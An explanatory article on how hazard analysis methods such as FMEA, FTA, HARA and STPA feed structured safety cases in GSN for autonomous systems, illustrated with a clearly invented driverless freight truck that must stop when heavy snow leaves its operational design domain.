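# Using hazard analysis to explain and decide on the safety of autonomous systems

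## What does a hazard analysis produce, and what is a safety case?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, their causes, and measures that would prevent them. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers in aviation, rail, mining and the car industry use both. Both matter more for autonomous systems, which do a job such as driving without moment-to-moment human control, because no person is there to correct a mistake as it happens. The analysis gives engineers a list of dangers and requirements, but the list does not settle whether the machine should be allowed to run. Developers therefore turn the results into an argument for the people who must decide.

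In an invented example, an automated truck carries freight along a motorway between two hubs with nobody in the cab. Its developer designed it for certain roads, speeds and weather, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD excludes heavy snowfall, which here means snow that cuts visibility below 400 metres. If heavy snow begins during a trip, the truck has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safe state, for instance by stopping on the hard shoulder.

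### Hazards, and the record of them

A hazard is a state of the system that, in some conditions, can lead to harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear power plant. Engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the escape is the hazard. By the same reasoning, driving through heavy snow too fast to stop within the distance the sensors cover is a hazard for the truck, but the snow itself is not. A worn brake or a dirty camera is a possible cause of that hazard.

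The word "hazard" has a narrower meaning in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic functions, where a hazard has to come from a malfunction. That definition poorly fits a truck whose parts all meet their specification but whose sensors cannot reach far enough through snow. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as designed but are still inadequate. Its vocabulary also differs, and *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (2025) lists mismatched definitions of similar terms among the obstacles to using the standards and methods together.

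Engineers keep a hazard log, an up-to-date record of each hazard with its causes, severity, measures and status. An entry stays open until someone has put the measure in place and checked it. The risk that remains after all the measures is called the residual risk. For example, unless the operator parks the truck all winter, a snow squall will eventually arrive faster than the truck can leave the road.

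### What goes into each method, and what comes out

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail and how that failure would affect the whole system. The result is a table of failures and consequences. One row might record that a blocked washer nozzle leaves the truck's front camera dirty. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from one unwanted event, such as the truck failing to brake, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The result is a tree whose branches join through AND and OR gates. If the analyst can assign a probability to each basic failure, the tree also gives a probability for the unwanted event.

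Leveson and Thomas object that this kind of analysis assumes that parts fail at random and behave the same alone as they do together, and that software meets neither condition. Their best example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Every part had met its requirements. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, make the same distinction between unreliable and unsafe systems, since a part can fail without endangering anyone and a system can endanger people even when no part has failed.

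ISO 26262 prescribes a method called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The team starts from a description of one function of the vehicle, lists how the function could malfunction, and pairs each hazard with a driving situation. It then rates every pair for severity, for exposure (how often the situation arises, from E0, almost never, to E4, very frequently) and for controllability, from C0 to C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines controllability as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with ordinary training, to avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. A pair that needs nothing beyond ordinary quality management is labelled QM. For the other pairs, the team writes safety goals, the top-level requirements on which later design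 work is based. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) points out that the method covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics.

Companies seldom publish a HARA, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete one, for a driverless vehicle that follows roadworks crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways at no more than 12 km/h. It has 17 safety goals. The goal of not crossing the hard-shoulder line was first rated ASIL D, which would have placed the strictest demands on the sensors, software and steering. The team then added a goal that capped the steering angle, so that a faulty vehicle would drift into the traffic lane more slowly and other drivers would have longer to react. This lowered the line-crossing goal to ASIL B, and the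 steering cap was rated ASIL D instead.

### HARA without a driver

Removing the driver disrupts this procedure, starting with the controllability rating. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* states that this rating generally rises to C3, the worst class, from level 3 upward on the industry's automation scale of 0 to 5. At level 3, software does the driving and a person takes over on request. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), the result is high ASILs for both the driving software and the older vehicle parts beneath it. Those parts then need a new analysis against stricter requirements than their makers planned for.

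How far controllability applies to a driverless vehicle depends on whose reactions count. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote a definition that mentions only the driver, and conclude that the measure cannot apply directly at levels 4 and 5, where no person takes part in the driving. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, describe it as the possibility for the persons involved to avoid an accident. That includes motorists behind the truck, whom Stolte and colleagues relied on when they lowered their rating. Under this wider definition, a driverless truck still has a controllability rating, but the rating depends on how other road users react, which Stolte's team could estimate only by expert judgement.

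Warg and colleagues go further and find trouble in the method's whole treatment of situations:

- The number of situations is virtually infinite unless the ODD is very small, so nobody can argue convincingly that the list is complete.
- Exposure is no longer a given. An automated vehicle that keeps a longer gap or slows down earlier meets fewer emergencies, so the figure that the team feeds into the analysis depends on the design under analysis.
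- A fault is not dangerous in itself. Brakes that can manage only 4 m/s² endanger people when a driver expects more from them; software that has the right figure for its own brakes can simply drive more gently.
- A HARA fixes one frequency for each condition, while real frequencies change with time and place. Their example is snow on the road, which depends on the season.

They propose not listing situations in this step. A developer would set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from scraped bodywork to deaths, then define incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one. Each type gets a share of the allowed frequency, and the shares within a class must add up to less than its maximum. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work at the truck developer Torc Robotics, keep the structure of HARA and supplement controllability with transferability, a measure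 of how reliably a vehicle hands over from its main driving function to a fallback that reaches a safe state in the time available. Both ideas are proposals, and Shinde and colleagues say theirs does not replace the standard's processes.

### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses no ratings. Its creator, Leveson, treats safety as a control problem, so the analyst looks for harmful decisions as well as broken parts.

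In the first step, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then restates each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this level. In the second step, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For the truck, a remote operations centre might be at the top, the driving software below it, and the brakes and steering at the bottom, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller has rules for choosing commands and a stored description of the state of the world, called its process model.

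In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. With the truck's minimal risk manoeuvre, the software may fail to start the manoeuvre when heavy snow begins, start it on a stretch with no hard shoulder so that the truck stops in a live lane, start it too late, or end it before the truck has left the lane. Each of these is an unsafe control action. The analyst has to state the circumstances that make it unsafe, since almost any command is safe in some circumstances.

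The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft landing on a wet runway. The wheels skim over the water and turn too slowly, so the automatic brake controller gets no touchdown signal. Its process model still has the aircraft in the air, so it does not brake. Teams finish with the diagram and written lists of losses, hazards, constraints, unsafe control actions and scenarios, and turn the scenarios into safety requirements. Since March 2025, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) has formally defined the method's steps and deliverables.

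It is hard to judge from STPA's advocates how much better it is than the older methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost, and they refer readers to past workshop presentations for support. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, is favourable but less sweeping. She warns that even a narrow system can lead to an extensive analysis, finds the handbook vague on the fourth step, and recommends STPA as a supplement to established methods.

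### A few rows from the truck's analysis

The entries below are invented, as an illustration of what an STPA team might write.

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Loss | People die or suffer injury. |
| Hazard | The truck travels too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover. |
| Unsafe control action | The driving software does not start the minimal risk manoeuvre when heavy snow begins. |
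| Cause A | Snow cakes the visibility sensor, and the software goes on using the last good reading. |
| Constraint for cause A | The software must treat a blocked or silent visibility sensor as heavy snow. |
| Cause B | The software waits for a regional weather feed to confirm the sensor's reading, and the feed runs up to 30 minutes late. |
| Constraint for cause B | The software must start the manoeuvre within 60 seconds of a sensor reading below 400 metres, whatever the weather feed shows. |

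An engineer can act on this at once. Somebody deciding whether the truck should run cannot, because three things are missing.

One question is whether the list of hazards is complete. Contributors to Stolte's analysis, some with more than ten years' experience, found it hard to cover everything for a vehicle slower than most cyclists, and warned that expert knowledge alone might miss scenarios. STPA helps in part. Leveson and Thomas call its four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but these cover only the ways a command already in the control diagram can go wrong. They don't help the team find a command, circumstance or cause it never thought of.

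The table also holds no evidence that the measures work. "Within 60 seconds" is a requirement that the truck may not meet, and even a manoeuvre that starts on time may end badly if a snowplough has filled the hard shoulder with snow. Shinde and colleagues use a four-class scale to compare the fallback a developer claims from the design with the fallback that tests support in a given place and condition. If the tested fallback falls one class short, the developer must qualify the claim, test more or shrink the ODD. If it falls two or more classes short, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the design or the ODD changes.

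A reader also cannot tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because STPA considers worst cases and does not estimate likelihoods. Berger describes an optional scoring scheme that ranks the results. This helps a team decide what to fix first, but it does not set a level at which the team may stop. Warg and colleagues want numerical limits, but they leave the numbers blank and say that what counts as safe enough for automated driving is an open question.

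### From results to a safety case

A safety argument is the reasoning that links claims about safety to the evidence for them. A safety case is that argument together with the evidence and the context it refers to. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club, ties the claim to "a given context", and regulators word their definitions differently. Context matters here because a safety case for a snow-free ODD does not show that the truck is safe in a blizzard.

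Developers can write the argument as prose, but many draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. GSN has six main elements, shown here with SCSC's examples.

| Element | Drawn as | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | System X can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards |
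| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that limits or explains a claim | All identified system hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for using a claim or strategy | A domain standard permits the approach |

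Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of a GSN argument. A solid arrowhead (SupportedBy) runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and a hollow one (InContextOf) attaches context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are forbidden, so no claim can support itself, directly or indirectly. In the example for assumptions, the argument assumes that the hazard list is complete, which Stolte's experts struggled with, and nothing supports that assumption. The notation makes the gap easy to find but doesn't fill it, and SCSC says that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

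Several groups read a safety case, each to make a different decision. Engineers decide what to change in the design and which tests to run next. Release authorities, the executives or safety boards who sign for the company, decide whether the truck may start work, on which roads and under what restrictions. Independent assessors decide whether the evidence supports the claims, and report where it does not. Regulators decide whether to allow the truck on public roads, and later whether to restrict or ban it. SCSC names developers, engineers, assessors and certification authorities as key stakeholders, and Berger would show STPA results to managers, designers and others responsible for the system. Neither mentions the public, but people who drive near the truck bear part of its residual risk. They have to decide whether to accept the truck on their roads, mostly from what the company and the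 regulator choose to publish.

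## How are hazard analysis results turned into a structured argument?

The simplest way to use a hazard analysis in a safety case is to attach it. An engineer writes a goal such as "the truck can always brake" and draws a solution circle beneath it labeled "fault tree". Readers then have to search the whole document to find which branch of the tree supports the goal. In *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, Gleirscher and Carlan (2017) count such bulk references among the reasons why safety arguments stay too abstract to deserve much confidence. They propose a pattern, an argument template that engineers fill in for their own system. The template follows the steps of the analysis, so that each hazard, cause and measure gets its own claim.

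### From a hazard to a tested measure

The pattern has three modules. The first contains the claim that the design deals with the system's hazards, and it sorts those hazards into two groups. One group is single failures that are enough to endanger people, which engineers look for with FMEA. The other is dangerous system-level events, which they look for with FTA or STPA.

The causal-reasoning module connects each hazard to its causes. Its form depends on the method:

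- With FTA, engineers argue over minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event. Engineers take the more probable sets and either design each one out or push its failure rate below an acceptable maximum.
- With FMEA, they argue over the failures with a high risk priority number, a score that ranks the rows of the table, and pair each failure with the design changes that deal with it. The analysis ran from the part to its effect. The argument runs the other way, because it begins with the dangerous effect.
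- With STPA, they start from an accident, list the hazards and unsafe control actions behind it, and name the design measure that removes each one.

Under any of the methods, engineers can add process measures such as unit tests, reviews or checks on material.

The countermeasure module then breaks each design change into separate claims. Engineers have to show that they identified the requirements for the change, implemented them, and verified the result.

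Gleirscher and Carlan apply this approach to a simplified controller for one train door, using FTA and FMEA. The door must stay locked while the train moves, and the train must not move while the door is unlocked. In the fault tree for "train departs with open doors", one minimal cut set combines a faulty optical encoder with faulty infrared sensors, and the countermeasure is to use more robust sensors. The FMEA adds a failure in which the controller calculates the wrong door position. The countermeasures for this failure are the robust sensors, a new fault-detection function in the controller, and a check of the wiring during integration. For the fault-detection function, the countermeasure module contains the requirement that the controller detects inconsistent data, followed by evidence that engineers built and verified the function, so a reader can trace the hazard of an open door on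 a moving train to a specific test report.

For simplicity, the pattern omits common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the encoder and the infrared sensors in the same cut set each fail on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, they fail together on one trip in 100 million. If one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both, such as meltwater or a shared power supply, they fail together on about one trip in a million. An argument that lists the cut set and cites the smaller figure would look complete but understate how often both fail by a factor of about 100. The truck faces this problem in a snowstorm, which can cover its camera, laser scanner and visibility sensor at once.

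There is little evidence that engineers can use the pattern. Gleirscher and Carlan developed it for a practical course at the Technical University of Munich with 18 master's students. Groups of three analysed a car's anti-lock brakes, an air traffic collision avoidance system and the train door, using FTA, FMEA and STPA. They then designed safety measures and wrote a safety argument, having seen a first version of the pattern in a tutorial. Four of the six groups could use the pattern directly to build an argument from their own analysis.

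So trained students can usually follow the pattern soon after someone explains it to them. The paper does not compare them with groups that worked without the pattern, report any measure of how good their arguments were, or explain why two of the six groups could not use it. Gleirscher and Carlan conclude that software engineers will find the pattern easy to understand and apply, but six groups of students are not enough to show that. They call the evaluation preliminary and planned an experiment with practitioners.

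They also give a reason to expect better arguments, though the trial did not test it. People who build a safety case tend to collect evidence that the system is safe, whereas in this pattern the evidence comes from analyses meant to find hazards. This helps only to the extent that the analysis was thorough. Gleirscher and Carlan leave the adequacy of the evidence out of scope, assuming a proper hazard analysis and improving the steps that follow it.

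### Writing the STPA steps as goals

*Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* (Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) also uses a train door as its example and works through the STPA in detail. The top goal of the argument is that the controller is free from unacceptable risks leading to three accidents: a passenger falls out, a closing door hits a passenger, or a passenger cannot get out in an emergency. The lists that STPA produces become context elements in the diagram, and each item on a list becomes a goal.

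In one branch, the hazard is that the door closes on a person in the doorway. An unsafe control action that can lead to this hazard is that the controller does not command the door to open while someone is standing there. One cause is a flaw in the controller's process model, which does not reflect that the door must open in this situation. The matching requirement is that the controller commands the door to open whenever someone is in the doorway and the door is partly open.

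The branch ends with the goal that engineers have implemented and verified the requirement correctly and completely. This goal carries a small diamond, the GSN symbol for an undeveloped claim, because implementation and verification fall outside STPA. Gleirscher and Carlan's countermeasure module could supply the missing argument. The branch also assumes that identifying and elaborating the scenarios and causes mitigates the unsafe control action. Read literally, this is false, since writing down that a sensor is unreliable does not make it reliable. Only implementing the requirements can mitigate the action.

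Size is also a difficulty. The train door alone has 13 unsafe control actions, plus three safe ones that become unsafe if not followed. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani count dozens of resulting scenarios and dozens of diagrams.

Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024) automate much of this drawing in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*. They keep the system design, the STPA and the safety case in one model, written in the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), a diagram language for engineering design. A script reads the STPA results and generates a safety case with six levels. They demonstrate the framework on a system that warns pilots of other aircraft.

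| Level | What the goals concern | Example from the collision avoidance system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses | An aircraft is lost in a traffic accident |
| 2 | Hazards | Two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation |
| 3 | Control actions | The system's advisory to the pilot |
| 4 | Unsafe control actions | No advisory although another aircraft is on a collision course |
| 5 | Loss scenarios | The pilot has selected the wrong operating mode |
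| 6 | Mitigations | Feedback to the pilot about the mode |

Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani go straight from the hazards to the unsafe control actions. Ahlbrecht and colleagues add a level for control actions, so that a forgotten command appears as a goal with nothing beneath it. For the truck, a command to resume driving after a stop would have its own goal at level 3, which would make the missing analysis visible.

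Ahlbrecht and colleagues also attach a justification to every assumption, which GSN does not require. Many of these justifications are tasks. For example, the assumption that the team has found every way the advisory could be unsafe is justified by a peer review of the team's list. The software records whether the team considers the task sufficient and whether anyone has done it. In the demonstration, the team had accepted the peer review as sufficient but had not carried it out, and the software flagged an error.

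The demonstration is incomplete, and its creators say they had not yet analysed every control action or finished the lowest levels. It shows that the script and the checks work, but nobody has measured whether engineers who use them miss fewer hazards. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that generating a safety case does not make its argument correct, and that automation may create a false sense of confidence. A script can detect an empty field, but not a missing entry in a list that looks complete.

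### Inside and outside the ODD

These patterns start from hazards and mostly take the system's surroundings for granted, but an autonomous system also needs an argument about its surroundings. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Their institute, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, first issued the guidance in 2022.

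SACE has eight stages, which run alongside ordinary engineering work. They cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, the safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the context, and verification. Each stage ends when engineers fill in a GSN pattern with the documents they have just produced, so the argument develops as the system does. The stages repeat because a late design decision may reveal a hazard that requires the team to revisit the list of scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to supply their own definition of "sufficiently safe", and they do not cover safety management after deployment.

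The top-level claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life splits into claims about safe operation inside and outside the ODD. The argument also has to support a claim that the ODD covers every relevant feature of the surroundings in enough detail. For example, if a robot's ODD only lists "doors", the robot may not detect a glass one.

Another addition is the assurance claim point, a black square on the diagram that marks where readers need a reason for confidence in an element. The list of hazardous scenarios has one. Most arguments treat such a list as context that the reader simply accepts, but SACE requires a separate argument for it, with its own evidence.

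The seventh stage covers what happens when the system leaves its ODD. Engineers argue that the system recognises the boundary, follows a strategy that minimises risk outside it, and stays safe while crossing in either direction. The boundary can be hard to recognise. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and there is no clear moment when the robot leaves its ODD.

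Sensors seldom measure the boundary itself, so engineers often need an indirect measure. For example, a car whose ODD sets a maximum rainfall can use the point at which its wipers switch to fast. This is acceptable in the York example because the wipers switch in lighter rain than the ODD's limit, so the car reacts early. The team must then consider four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and coming back in. In each case, the system may react too early or too late, or its conclusion may be wrong or last for too long or too short a time.

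Handing control to a person is one strategy outside the ODD, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds after taking over an automated car to steer it steadily. They expect the problem to be worse when the operator is remote. A plan for the truck that relied on the operations centre to steer it through a squall would have to allow for this delay.

### The truck's argument

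*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) presents an argument for this situation. It considers automated trucks that drive between hubs on motorways and slip roads, with heavy snowfall excluded from the ODD. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three goals support this claim: the software classifies the ODD conditions correctly, it recognises when the truck leaves the ODD, and leaving the ODD triggers the minimal risk manoeuvre.

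The table below fills in that argument with the rows of the truck's hazard table. The numbering follows Loba and colleagues, except for G1.4, which is new here. The evidence is invented.

| Goal | Claim | Rows of the hazard table behind it | Evidence the team would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD | Loss; hazard; unsafe control action | The goals below |
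| G1.1.1 | The software determines the road type correctly | None | Test drives, including motorway diversions |
| G1.1.2 | The software determines snowfall correctly | Cause A and its constraint | Tests with a caked sensor and a silent one; comparison with a reference instrument |
| G1.2 | The software recognises that the truck is leaving its ODD | Cause B and the part of its constraint about the weather feed | Replays of recorded trips with the feed 30 minutes late |
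| G1.3 | A recognised exit starts the manoeuvre | The 60-second limit in the constraint for cause B | Timed tests on a track |
| G1.4 | The manoeuvre ends with the truck stopped in a safe place | None | Not yet developed |

G1.1.1 and G1.1.2 together support the claim that the software classifies the ODD conditions correctly. The unsafe control action, in which the software does not start the manoeuvre when heavy snow begins, appears only at the top of the argument because it can happen in three ways. The software may misread the snow, read it correctly but not treat it as an exit from the ODD, or recognise the exit and still drive on. Ruling out this unsafe control action therefore requires G1.1.2, G1.2 and G1.3 to all hold.

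Two goals have no supporting row in the hazard table. The table covers only snow, so it doesn't support the claim about road types, though a diversion onto a country road could take the truck out of its ODD in fine weather. G1.4 is included because starting the manoeuvre doesn't help if the truck then stops in a live lane. The STPA of the manoeuvre identified that case and the case in which the manoeuvre ends too soon, but the table omits both. Loba and colleagues put starting and completing the manoeuvre in one goal, which makes this gap easier to overlook.

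Loba and colleagues' own example starts from a general pattern with a larger omission. The pattern has goals only for classifying conditions and recognising an exit, so they had to add the goal that an exit triggers the manoeuvre. Without it, a truck that detected every snowstorm but kept driving would satisfy both of the original goals. Loba and colleagues say that such an omission points to a lack of rigour in writing the pattern, and that its maintainers should correct it for later projects too. Anyone who reuses a pattern has to check whether its goals, if all true, are enough to establish the claim above them.

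Gleirscher and Carlan's countermeasure module adds one more level to the argument. For cause B, the team has to show that 60 seconds is the right limit, that the released software contains it, and that the truck meets it on the track. The last two are routine, but the 60-second limit needs its own argument. At 80 km/h the truck covers about 1.3 kilometres in 60 seconds. If it can slow by 2 m/s² on snow, it needs roughly 125 metres to stop once the brakes take hold. Assuming the sensors reach about as far as the visibility, the truck can still stop in time when the manoeuvre begins, unless a squall cuts visibility from 400 metres to nearly 125 within the minute. Weather records can show whether squalls on this motorway do that, and until somebody checks them, the 60-second limit is a guess. The team could also make the truck slow down as soon as the reading drops, without waiting for the manoeuvre.

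The York guidance exposes another weakness in the same constraint. The constraint refers to a sensor reading below 400 metres, but the ODD refers to the real visibility. If the sensor can read 50 metres too high, the truck might drive on through snow with a real visibility of 360 metres and a reading of 410. To prevent this, the software would need to react to readings below 450 metres, but a higher threshold causes more false alarms, which are also undesirable.

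SACE's method for finding hazardous scenarios shows this drawback clearly. For each decision, the analyst combines the real state of the world with the state stored in the system and the options open to it, and asks what follows. The hazard table covers snow that the software has missed, but not the reverse case, in which the weather is clear, the process model wrongly records heavy snow, and the truck stops needlessly on the hard shoulder, where another vehicle may hit it. The constraint for cause A makes this case more frequent, because it has the software treat a sensor blocked by mud in July as heavy snow. Since the measure against one hazard has produced another, the team must either add a row for the new hazard or change the measure, for instance by fitting a second sensor.

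Writing the argument has therefore sent the engineers back to the analysis several times, which is a good reason to start early. Loba and colleagues find that the car industry commonly assembles the argument after the other work is complete. They prefer to develop it together with the vehicle, following the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who described a preliminary version at the requirements stage, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one, with full evidence, before the system enters service. If engineers start the argument only when the sensors are in production, they can still discover that the truck needs a second sensor, but by then the change is expensive. The argument also matters after release, when engineers have to monitor whether claims such as G1.1.2 still hold and trace what each change affects.

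### Has the team found all the hazards?

Every argument described here depends on a list of identified hazards. If the list is missing a hazard, the claim "All identified hazards are mitigated" can still be true, and the diagram will look the same. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani say that analysts commonly miss scenarios, causes and requirements in STPA's fourth step, though they don't measure how many. In the truck example, one short exercise revealed an unnecessary stop that the table had left out.

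A team can offer several kinds of evidence that its list is complete, and each kind runs out somewhere.

Evidence of coverage is the easiest kind to produce. With the six-level safety case, the team can show that it has examined every command in the control diagram and found causes for every unsafe version. But STPA covers only what is in the diagram. If nobody drew the link through which the operations centre can cancel a manoeuvre, the safety case will have no empty field to show that the command was missed.

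Review by other people is harder to fake. SACE suggests an independent review of the scenarios by a suitably qualified and experienced person, further analysis to corroborate the first, and simulation. An outsider may ask about the cancelled manoeuvre because they did not draw the diagram. But reviewers with similar training and experience to the team may share its blind spots, and the specialists who analysed the German roadworks vehicle were worried about how much expert knowledge alone could cover.

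Using two methods helps for a similar reason. Gleirscher and Carlan call their train-door argument complete in the sense that it goes both from failures to effects, using FMEA, and from effects to failures, using FTA. This is a narrow sense of "complete", because both analyses start from the same description of the door and both can miss a hazard that comes from outside it. For the truck, one such hazard is snow that a plough has piled on the hard shoulder. An analyst won't find it from any list of the truck's parts or commands.

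Field data can reveal hazardous situations that nobody thought of, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend comparing the listed scenarios with those that systems meet in operation. But finding no unlisted situations is limited evidence that the list is complete. Suppose engineers review a million kilometres of recorded driving and find no hazardous situation that is missing from the list. If such situations arise at random at a steady rate, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about three per million kilometres, because at three they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. A fleet of 100 trucks that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year could still meet up to 30 unlisted situations a year. This estimate also assumes that the reviewers recognise hazardous situations and that the record resembles future driving. The second assumption probably fails for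 heavy snow, because the truck's operator tries to keep it out of snow.

A developer can also shrink the problem by narrowing the ODD. A motorway between two hubs presents fewer unexpected situations than a city street, and Hawkins and colleagues think nobody can write an exhaustive list of scenarios for somewhere like a city street. However, the truck may still accidentally run into any condition that the developer excludes. Inside the ODD, SACE recommends keeping the set of unidentified scenarios as small as possible and building systems resilient enough to cope with some unforeseen ones. Outside it, SACE accepts that engineers can analyse only what they can imagine, and relies on a strategy that minimises risk once the system has left the ODD.

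The wording of SACE's pattern fits badly with these limits. The top goal in the argument about hazardous scenarios says that "all" of them have been identified, while the explanation beside it refers to sufficient identification. A developer could defend only the weaker claim. For the truck, the team might write that two analyses with different methods, an outside review and a stated number of recorded kilometres revealed no hazards missing from the list. A reader can check that statement and judge how well it supports the argument. For general-purpose AI models the difficulty begins earlier, since *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds it unclear which hazardous events their developers should look for.

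Work on those models also offers ways to handle the doubt that remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out a rule under which one unsupported claim makes every claim above it unsupported, up to the top of the argument. By that rule the truck's G1 fails today because of G1.4, which is reasonable, since someone can still develop G1.4. But no amount of work can fully support a claim that the hazard list is complete, so every safety case containing that claim would fail. The same paper, building on work by the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, separates doubts about the reasoning and the evidence from doubts about the context, meaning outside factors that the developer doesn't control, which it compares to the ODD. Much of what a hazard list may lack belongs to the context, and the paper suggests monitoring the system in operation as one way to deal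 with it.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The form has fields for the measures against the defeater, how reliable those measures are likely to be, and the remaining risk. Where no measure is feasible, the developer has to monitor for signs of trouble and have a procedure ready.

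For the truck, one card would record the doubt that the list may be missing a hazard that occurs in snow. The measures might be having an outside team do a second STPA and checking every minimal risk manoeuvre in service against the list. The truck's team would have to enter a low figure for reliability in the first winter, because it would have few snowy trips to learn from. Under remaining risk, it would have to write that a crash may be the first sign of a missing hazard.

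## How do developers use the argument to decide on a release and explain it to others?

Unsupported claims show a development team what work is missing, and the truck's argument has several. The claim that the software determines snowfall correctly (G1.1.2) needs a test, because nobody has compared the visibility sensor with a reference instrument. It also depends on a clean sensor, and no depot procedure covers cleaning, so the company needs to add one. The claim that the truck ends its manoeuvre in a safe place (G1.4) has no support, because the software has no information about where ploughs have piled up snow. The truck needs another safety measure, such as a feed of ploughing reports or a rule to leave the motorway at the last exit before the snow.

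If the team finds these gaps during design, it can choose the best remedy for each. A month before launch, the easiest remedies are to reword the claim or search old records for something that seems to support it. Loba and colleagues cite a warning from the safety engineers Hobbs, Diemert and Joyce: if a company gathers evidence first and writes the argument afterwards, it shapes the argument to fit whatever evidence it has. Hobbs, Diemert and Joyce note that readers of ISO 26262 can treat the argument as something to finish just before deployment, whereas under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, a company can base its product development on the safety case.

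Loba and colleagues therefore want an outline of the argument at the start of every design iteration, when there is still little to put in it. They base this on earlier literature and their own experience in the car industry, and have not measured how much rework an early outline saves. The truck developer Torc says it collects test results and other evidence continuously for a similar reason, to have fewer last-minute surprises.

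An early argument also lets managers measure progress, though only crudely. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks in the United States, reported that the safety case for its Dallas–Houston route was "97% closed" at the end of October 2024, and promised not to launch driverless operations until the case was closed. A percentage like this gives little information about the claims that remain. For example, the invented truck's team could close four of the five lowest goals and report 80 per cent, but if the open goal is G1.4, the truck could still stop in a live lane.

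### One argument, several documents

Most people who have to act on a safety argument will never read all of it. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, Loba and colleagues propose that a company keep one core argument and derive a document from it for each audience. Executives get a release document, the public gets a safety report, and certifiers get a conformity case, which relates the evidence to the standards and rules the vehicle must meet.

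Without a shared argument, each department tends to write its own account of the risk. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) say that many organisations have conflicting views of risk even among their own teams, and that regulators often receive an incomplete and optimistic view. They give no figures, and their firm, Edge Case Research, sells help with this problem, but it has also worked with many developers.

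The table shows how the truck's company might divide up one result. In this invented example, the software missed heavy snow in 2 of 400 test runs with artificial snow.

| Document | Reader's decision | What it contains about snow | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core argument | Engineers decide what to change or test next | G1.1.2, the test report, the assumption that artificial snow affects the sensor as natural snow does, and open doubts | Nothing |
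| Release document | Executives decide whether, where and how the trucks may start | The two misses, what could follow from a miss, and a proposed ban on trips when the forecast includes snow | The test set-up and most of the reasoning between goals |
| Safety report | The public decides whether to accept the trucks | The truck checks for heavy snow and pulls over, and it missed the snow in 2 of 400 tests | The assumption about artificial snow, and design details that the company keeps secret |
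| Conformity case | Certifiers decide whether the truck meets each requirement | Each clause about recognising the edge of the ODD, with the matching test report | Risks that no clause covers |

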